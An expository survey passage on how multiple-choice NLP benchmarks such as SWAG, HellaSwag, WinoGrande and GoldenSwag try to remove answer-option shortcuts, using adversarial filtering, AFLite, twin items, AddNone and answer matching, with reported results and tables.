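The final classifier combined four models that used length and probability, the words in an ending, runs of two to five words, and the pattern of the 100 most common words. Its accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance. A worker then saw the real ending with five of the surviving distractors, and the item stayed in the dataset if the worker ranked the real ending first or second. The dataset cost $23,000, or about 20 cents per item. The best model at the time scored 59.2%, compared with 88% for people.

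BERT came out within months of SWAG and scored 86.7% on it. To find out why, Zellers and colleagues trained and tested BERT on altered versions of SWAG while building HellaSwag. BERT scored 74.8% from the endings alone. When it had the description but the words of each ending were shuffled, its score fell by less than ten points. With shuffled endings and no description, it scored 60.4%, more than the best earlier model had scored on complete items. BERT needed only 64 training items to beat that model. Either SWAG's cues are very easy to learn, or BERT already had some of the relevant knowledge from pretraining.

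The language model that generated SWAG's wrong endings was a large part of the problem. When Zellers and colleagues reran the filtering loop with BERT as the classifier, BERT's accuracy stayed at about 75% or higher on endings from SWAG's small language model but fell below 30% on endings from GPT-1. Filtering can only select from the endings a model has generated, and too few of SWAG's could pass for human writing.

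### How HellaSwag improved on SWAG

HellaSwag used GPT-1 to write the distractors and BERT to filter them. It also added how-to articles. For these articles, BERT's accuracy after filtering settled at about 35% with one-sentence endings, 40% with two sentences and 50% with three, because longer endings gave GPT-1 more chances to make a detectable mistake. HellaSwag used two sentences as a compromise. People still found the machine-written endings ridiculous, but BERT often couldn't identify them.

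The human check partly undid the filtering. After filtering, BERT was at chance on the video captions (25.5%), but people scored only 60%. Workers then replaced distractors that seemed realistic, and the researchers kept the 25,000 captions on which workers agreed most. Human accuracy rose to 94%, and BERT scored 51.7% on the final test items. Distractors that are clearly wrong to people are evidently also easier for a model to reject, whether because of what they describe or how they are written.

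BERT trained on SWAG scored only 34.6% on HellaSwag. Training on HellaSwag transferred better, with BERT scoring 69% on SWAG's movie captions, a source HellaSwag doesn't include. Zellers and colleagues conclude that solving SWAG hardly required general commonsense reasoning. The 34.6% score is partly by design, though, because they chose HellaSwag's distractors to fool BERT.

"HellaSwag: Can a Machine Really Finish Your Sentence?" also estimates how well the dataset would hold up against stronger models. When the how-to items were filtered with the smaller version of BERT, the larger version scored 63% on them. The paper suggests, based on this result, that a somewhat stronger model would not be enough to solve the dataset. That was too optimistic, since the top leaderboard entry reached 93.9% the following year.

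The filter had also worked mainly against BERT. In a study of three benchmarks, Kavumba, Brassard and colleagues (2021), in *None the wiser?*, trained models on the answer options alone:

| Model, options only | HellaSwag | SWAG | Commonsense Explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 36.8% | 73.1% | 87.8% |
| RoBERTa | 70.5% | 79.1% | 85.3% |
| ALBERT | 76.2% | 81.1% | 85.7% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | 33.3% |

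On HellaSwag, which was filtered with BERT, RoBERTa scored 34 points higher than BERT. Kavumba and colleagues point out that being different from BERT may have been enough for RoBERTa to do better, even if it was no stronger. On Commonsense Explanation, which was not filtered with BERT, BERT scored slightly higher than RoBERTa.

Zellers and colleagues expected this sort of defeat and proposed that benchmarks should evolve, with each new version built using the best models available. They added that the method depends on language models writing nonsensical endings. Current models rarely write nonsense, so filtering their endings would probably select many distractors that are as sensible as the gold answer.

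### Discarding predictable items

WinoGrande's makers filtered whole items instead of distractors. Sakaguchi and colleagues collected 77,000 items from crowdworkers and kept the 53,000 that passed a check by three other workers. They then applied AFLite, a lightweight form of adversarial filtering:

1. Fine-tune RoBERTa on 6,000 items and discard those items. Use the model to turn each of the other 47,000 into an embedding.
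2. Train 64 linear classifiers, each on 10,000 random items, to predict the gold answer from the embedding. A linear classifier only adds up weighted features, so it can find simple patterns but can't do much reasoning of its own.
3. Have each classifier answer the items it didn't train on. An item's predictability score is the share of these answers that are right. In the first round, each item gets about 50 answers.
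4. Remove the 500 items with the highest scores, but only those that score at least 75%.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until a round removes fewer than 500 items or no more than 10,000 remain.

This left 12,282 items. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, describe the goal mathematically. If S is the set of remaining items, the filter should minimize

R(S) = (1/|S|) × Σ score(i)

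R(S) is the expected accuracy of a classifier on items held out from S. Finding the S with the lowest R(S) would mean comparing too many subsets, so AFLite approximates it by removing, in each round, the items that classifiers most often get right when those items are held out.

Sakaguchi and colleagues used KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, to measure how far apart the embeddings of WinoGrande items with different gold answers lie. Filtering with AFLite reduced the divergence from 2.53 to 0.12. Removing the same number of items at random reduced it only to 2.51, and removing items whose words predict the answer reduced it to 2.42. AFLite therefore removed patterns that simple word counts miss, such as flattering descriptions that match favourably presented people. The paper doesn't report accuracy on the unfiltered dataset.

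Le Bras and colleagues report that AFLite cut the training set of SNLI, the inference dataset, from 550,000 items to 182,000, and that the best model's accuracy fell from 92% to 62%. A large drop is unsurprising because the filter removes items that can be predicted from RoBERTa's own features. It is more important to know whether models learn more from the remaining items, so the table gives RoBERTa's accuracy on other inference tests after three kinds of training.

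| Test | All of SNLI | Random third | Filtered third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HANS, same words in a different arrangement | 88.4% | 56.6% | 94.1% |
| HANS, part of the first sentence repeated | 28.2% | 19.6% | 46.3% |
| HANS, complete phrase repeated | 21.7% | 13.8% | 38.5% |
| Items needing world knowledge or common sense | 51.8% | 56.4% | 53.9% |
| Items with added noise | 79.8% | 78.6% | 79.5% |

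HANS tests whether a model judges that one sentence follows from another just by matching words. For example, "The nurse near the driver sneezed" contains the words "the driver sneezed" but doesn't imply that the driver sneezed. Filtering the training data improved results on HANS a lot, but these figures cover only pairs in which the second sentence doesn't follow, so a model that had simply become more inclined to answer "doesn't follow" would also improve. On the items that need common sense, training on a random third of the data worked better than training on the filtered third.

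WinoGrande's own results also cast doubt on filtering. RoBERTa scored 79.1% on the filtered test set after training on 40,938 items, most of which AFLite had removed from the benchmark. When it trained only on the 9,248 filtered training items, it did no better than chance. The size of the training set can't explain this, because RoBERTa scored 74.7% after training on 10,234 items from the larger set. So RoBERTa learned something from the removed items that helps on the filtered test. Either it learned a cue that the filter had failed to remove from the test, or it gained knowledge or practice with the format, in which case the filter had removed useful material.

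### Balancing the answers

Sap and colleagues tried to prevent stylistic cues in Social IQA while collecting the data. They took some of the distractors from right answers to a different question about the same situation. For example, if Alex spilled the food, a right answer to "What did Alex need to do before this?" can be a distractor for "What will Alex want to do next?" That distractor was written as a right answer, so it shouldn't have the style of a deliberately wrong one.

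Borrowing answers as distractors seems to have helped, but BERT still scored 12 points above chance when it saw only the answer options. The other distractors, which workers wrote to be wrong, may contain cues. The borrowed answers may also create a new cue that depends on the question, because things people do before an event can be easy to tell apart from things they want afterwards.

Using right answers from other items as distractors can overcorrect for shortcuts. Ovcharov replaced the distractors in 197 legal exam items this way, matching them for type and length. Without the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 38.6% to 16.8%, well below the 25% expected by chance. With the question, it fell only from 79.2% to 74.6%. Ruling out Sonnet's choice and guessing among the other three options would score only 27.7%, so Ovcharov exaggerates in calling the new set as exploitable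 as the old one because a model could reverse its preference. Still, the right answers had become recognisable in a different way, and Ovcharov found no rule for choosing distractors that brought accuracy to chance.

Twin items are a more reliable remedy, because they make each option right once and wrong once. People wrote the twins for Balanced COPA by hand, which is slow. Kavumba and colleagues' AddNone method makes them automatically:

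1. Add "None of the above" as an extra option to every item.
2. Copy 90% of the items and replace the context in each copy with a similar one from elsewhere in the dataset, so that none of the original options fits.
3. Mark "None of the above" as the gold answer in the copies.

In one item, the model has to explain why the false statement "she danced to the piano" makes no sense. In the copy, this context is replaced with "he types using a piano", so the original gold answer, that a piano can't be danced to, no longer explains what is wrong.

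To test the method, Kavumba and colleagues trained models on the original or modified version of each dataset, then tested them on original items. They counted an item as easy if ALBERT or RoBERTa had solved it from the options alone, which was true of 84% of HellaSwag.

| Model and training on HellaSwag | All items | Easy | Hard | Without the description |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoBERTa, original | 81.3% | 89.1% | 39.1% | 65.6% |
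| RoBERTa, AddNone | 79.7% | 87.1% | 39.7% | 61.5% |
| ALBERT, original | 85.4% | 95.7% | 29.8% | 61.4% |
| ALBERT, AddNone | 84.7% | 92.8% | 41.3% | 53.3% |

ALBERT improved by 11.5 points on hard items, but RoBERTa barely changed. When the modified training set was the same size as the original, ALBERT's gain shrank to 7.2 points and RoBERTa did slightly worse than before. Both models stayed far above chance without the description, so AddNone reduced their reliance on cues but did not eliminate it.

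The method may still allow shortcuts. If a cue perfectly identifies which of the original options is the gold one, a model that always follows the cue still gets about 53% of items right in the modified dataset, and one that always chooses "None of the above" gets 47%. To do better, a model that uses the cue only has to detect whether the context belongs with the option the cue identifies, and matching words may be enough. Hand-written twins don't keep one option as the only serious candidate.

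### Cleaning up HellaSwag

Chizhov and colleagues found that most predictions on HellaSwag stay the same without the description, and they released a repaired subset called GoldenSwag. Using Claude 3.5 Sonnet's judgments, they removed items with faulty grammar, nonsense in the description or gold ending, or more than one good ending. They also removed items whose options differed in length by more than 30%, or by more than 15% if the gold ending was the longest. Finally, they removed every remaining item that at least seven of their ten models had answered correctly without the description. This left only 1,525 of the 10,042 validation items.

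Large models scored higher on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, and small ones scored lower. Shortcuts remained in GoldenSwag, although the small models scored below chance without the description. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen3-4B, a small language model, was trained on the options and learned to pick the gold ending without the description 87% of the time on HellaSwag and 93% on GoldenSwag.

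The filter removed items that untrained models could guess, but that doesn't necessarily remove the differences between human and machine writing. It may even have added a cue, because if small models tend to prefer a wrong ending in the remaining items, a trained model can learn to avoid the endings they prefer. The choice of items may also have made machine writing easier to recognise. Claude had found bad grammar in the descriptions of 95.7% of the video-caption items, so at most about 140 of these could remain. Nearly all of GoldenSwag must therefore come from how-to articles, whose longer endings give a model more text to judge.

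Given the 93% result, a low answer-only score from models that haven't trained on a benchmark is poor evidence that the benchmark has no cues. GoldenSwag may still be useful for testing a model that has never trained on it.

BenchMarker, by Balepur and colleagues, flags suspicious items and leaves the repair to the benchmark's makers. The researchers mainly apply it to ten benchmarks, of which five come from crowdworkers, four from student exams, and one, HellaSwag, from a language model. Models did worse on HellaSwag's items with shortcuts than on the rest, so removing those items would probably raise the average score by about 1.5 points rather than make the benchmark harder. A human editor could instead rewrite those items, which would keep the benchmark's size and range of subjects.

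### Taking the options away

A model can't exploit the answer options if it never sees them. Chandak and colleagues propose answer matching, in which the model receives only the question and writes its own answer. A second model then checks whether this answer means the same as a reference answer, normally the option that the benchmark marks as correct.

Their case against multiple choice starts from the experiment in which Qwen3-4B learned to answer from the options alone:

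| Benchmark | Chance level | Options only, after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% |
| TruthfulQA, version 2 | 50% | 83% |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |

MMLU-Pro has up to ten options per question instead of MMLU's four, but GPT-4 Turbo wrote many of the added wrong answers, which seems to have introduced new cues. Scores from the options alone may not carry over to normal testing, however. Qwen3-4B, without further training, got only 23% of MMLU-Pro right from the options, and Chandak and colleagues accept that a model may not use a shortcut when it also sees the question.

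To compare grading methods, they first used MATH, a set of competition problems for which a program can check whether a written answer is correct. They measured agreement with that program using Scott's π:

π = (A − E) / (1 − E)

A is the share of answers on which two graders agree, and E is the share on which they would agree by chance. If both graders pass half of the answers, E is 0.5, so agreement on 63% of answers gives a π of only 0.26.

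| How the answer is graded | Agreement (π) |
| --- | --- |
| Choosing the option with the highest probability after the question | 0.07 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Judging each option separately as true or false | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as judge, without a reference answer | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, comparing with a reference answer | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3, comparing with a reference answer | 0.98 |

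Most of the disagreement under multiple choice came from questions where the model chose the right option but wrote a wrong answer of its own. A realistic overall score can also hide errors on individual questions. Judging each option separately gave an accuracy of about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but it often accepted wrong answers and rejected right ones.

For questions with answers in ordinary language, the researchers graded 800 responses from four leading models to items from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They kept the 493 MMLU-Pro questions and 126 GPQA-Diamond questions that both graders thought were specific enough and had a single right answer. On these questions, recent models that compared responses with the reference answer agreed with human graders about as closely as the human graders agreed with each other. Even the small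 Qwen3-4B nearly reached that level of agreement. Switching to answer matching changed the ranking of several models and lowered scores on GPQA-Diamond by more than 20 points.

Testing models without answer options cost no more than testing them with multiple choice. Models wrote shorter responses without options, because when given options they often solved the problem first and then went through the choices one by one if their own answer wasn't listed.

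None of these tests involved everyday common sense, where questions are much less likely to have a single right answer. Alex might mop up, call the dog or order a takeaway, and a person would accept any of these. More than half of the academic questions failed the researchers' check that each was specific and had a single answer, and the share would probably be far larger on Social IQA or HellaSwag. Benchmark makers could list acceptable answers, but the list would never be complete. Chandak and colleagues also didn't test whether a model could fool the grader by giving vague answers or several answers at once.

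Answer matching removes only the cues in the options. A model can still answer the question about barometers by associating "barometer" with "pressure", or repeat an answer it has memorised.

### Filtering against one model

*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov's recent study of exams for Ukrainian judges, tests how robust filtering is. Ovcharov gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the options of every item in eight random orders, without the question, and rejected an item if Haiku chose correctly at least five times, which would happen by luck on 2.7% of items. This left 8,128 of the 11,990 items, on which Haiku scored 20.4% from the options alone.

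Other models then answered the surviving items without the questions. Some models favor certain answer letters, so Ovcharov subtracted the score each model would get from that preference alone.

| Model, options only | Accuracy | Points above letter habit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3% | 24.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9% | 10.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% | 8.1 |
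| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.4% | 3.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (the filter) | 20.4% | −4.3 |

The other 13 models that took no part in the filtering scored at most 1.6 points above what their letter habits alone would earn. On a sample of the rejected items, 11 of 12 other models scored between 52% and 79% without the question. So filtering with one model worked reasonably well against models of similar or lower ability but failed against the strongest.

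Memorisation doesn't seem to explain the failure. Ovcharov hid one distractor from each item and asked models to reproduce it, which they could hardly do from legal knowledge alone. Gemini reproduced it on 8.6% of items and GPT-5.4 on 6.4%, so they may have seen part of the exam. But when the question was removed, they were no more likely to answer those items correctly than the other items.

Knowledge of the law is a more likely explanation, since a model that knows more law can reject more wrong options. If so, which items survive a filter will always depend on how much the filter model knows. The study covers one exam and one filter model, so it can't show that every filter would fail in this way. Ovcharov suggests filtering with several models from different companies and accepting that fewer items will survive.

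Options that reveal little without the question offered better protection. Ovcharov ran the same test on 1,655 items from LEXam, a collection of Swiss law exams, in which the options only refer to numbered statements in the question, such as "i and iii". GPT-5.6 scored 80.8% with the question and Sonnet scored 64.2%, but both scored 22.8% without it. WinoGrande's options, which are names and objects, offer similar protection.

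### Comparing the methods

| Method | Cue it removes | Cost | Remaining weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filtering distractors (SWAG, HellaSwag) | Signs of machine writing that the filter detects | Many spare endings, repeated training and human checks | A stronger or different model finds other signs |
| AFLite (WinoGrande) | Simple patterns in RoBERTa's features | About three quarters of the checked items | May also discard useful knowledge |
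| Answers to another question (Social IQA) | The style of deliberately wrong answers | Low, since the answers already exist | The answer may not suit the type of question |
| Hand-written twins (Balanced COPA) | All cues in the options alone | A new question for each item | Word matching still works |
| AddNone | Part of the advantage from cues in the options | Very low | Cues still identify the only serious candidate |
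| GoldenSwag | Language errors, uneven lengths and items that models guess | 85% of the items | A trained model scores 93% without the description |
| BenchMarker | None until someone edits the flagged items | Running several models, then human editing | Some labels are wrong |
| Answer matching | All cues in the options | A second model, and the loss of many questions | Needs a question with few acceptable answers |
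| Options that refer to the question (LEXam) | All cues in the options alone | Restricts what the items can ask | Cues in the question remain |

Some of these methods can be combined. WinoGrande used twins, filtering and options that mean little without the sentence, and models scored at chance when the sentence was removed. But its filtering algorithm, AFLite, broke up some of the twin pairs, so adding one protection weakened another. Better protection against cues also doesn't guarantee a more informative score. Gevers and Daelemans found that revised benchmarks predicted performance on other tasks no better than the originals did.

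### How much should a benchmark balance?

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue that no single word in a complex language task should carry information about the gold answer, because a word's meaning depends on the words around it. By this very strict standard, every correlation between one word and the gold answer is spurious. In a two-option test like COPA, each word that appears in only one option should be in the gold answer exactly half the time.

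This gives benchmark makers a clear target, and they don't have to judge which correlations are legitimate. But balancing single words isn't enough. In Feng and colleagues' data, no single code word helped predict the answer, but a pair of them determined it. A maker who balanced all pairs would still have to deal with combinations of three words, and so on.

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) make this objection in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* and add that full balancing would be undesirable even if it were possible. Some correlations between words reflect common sense and knowledge of the world. "Predators" appears with "lions" more often than with "zebras" because lions hunt zebras. A dataset in which the two animals were predators equally often would remove this cue, but it would also penalize a model for using the fact that lions hunt zebras.

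One proposal is to give models richer context, let them decline to answer or ask for more information, and rely less on fine-tuning with large datasets. More context could help with a question about lions, for example. If a story said that a zebra had cornered a frightened lion cub, a model would need to know what lions usually do and also notice that this case is different.
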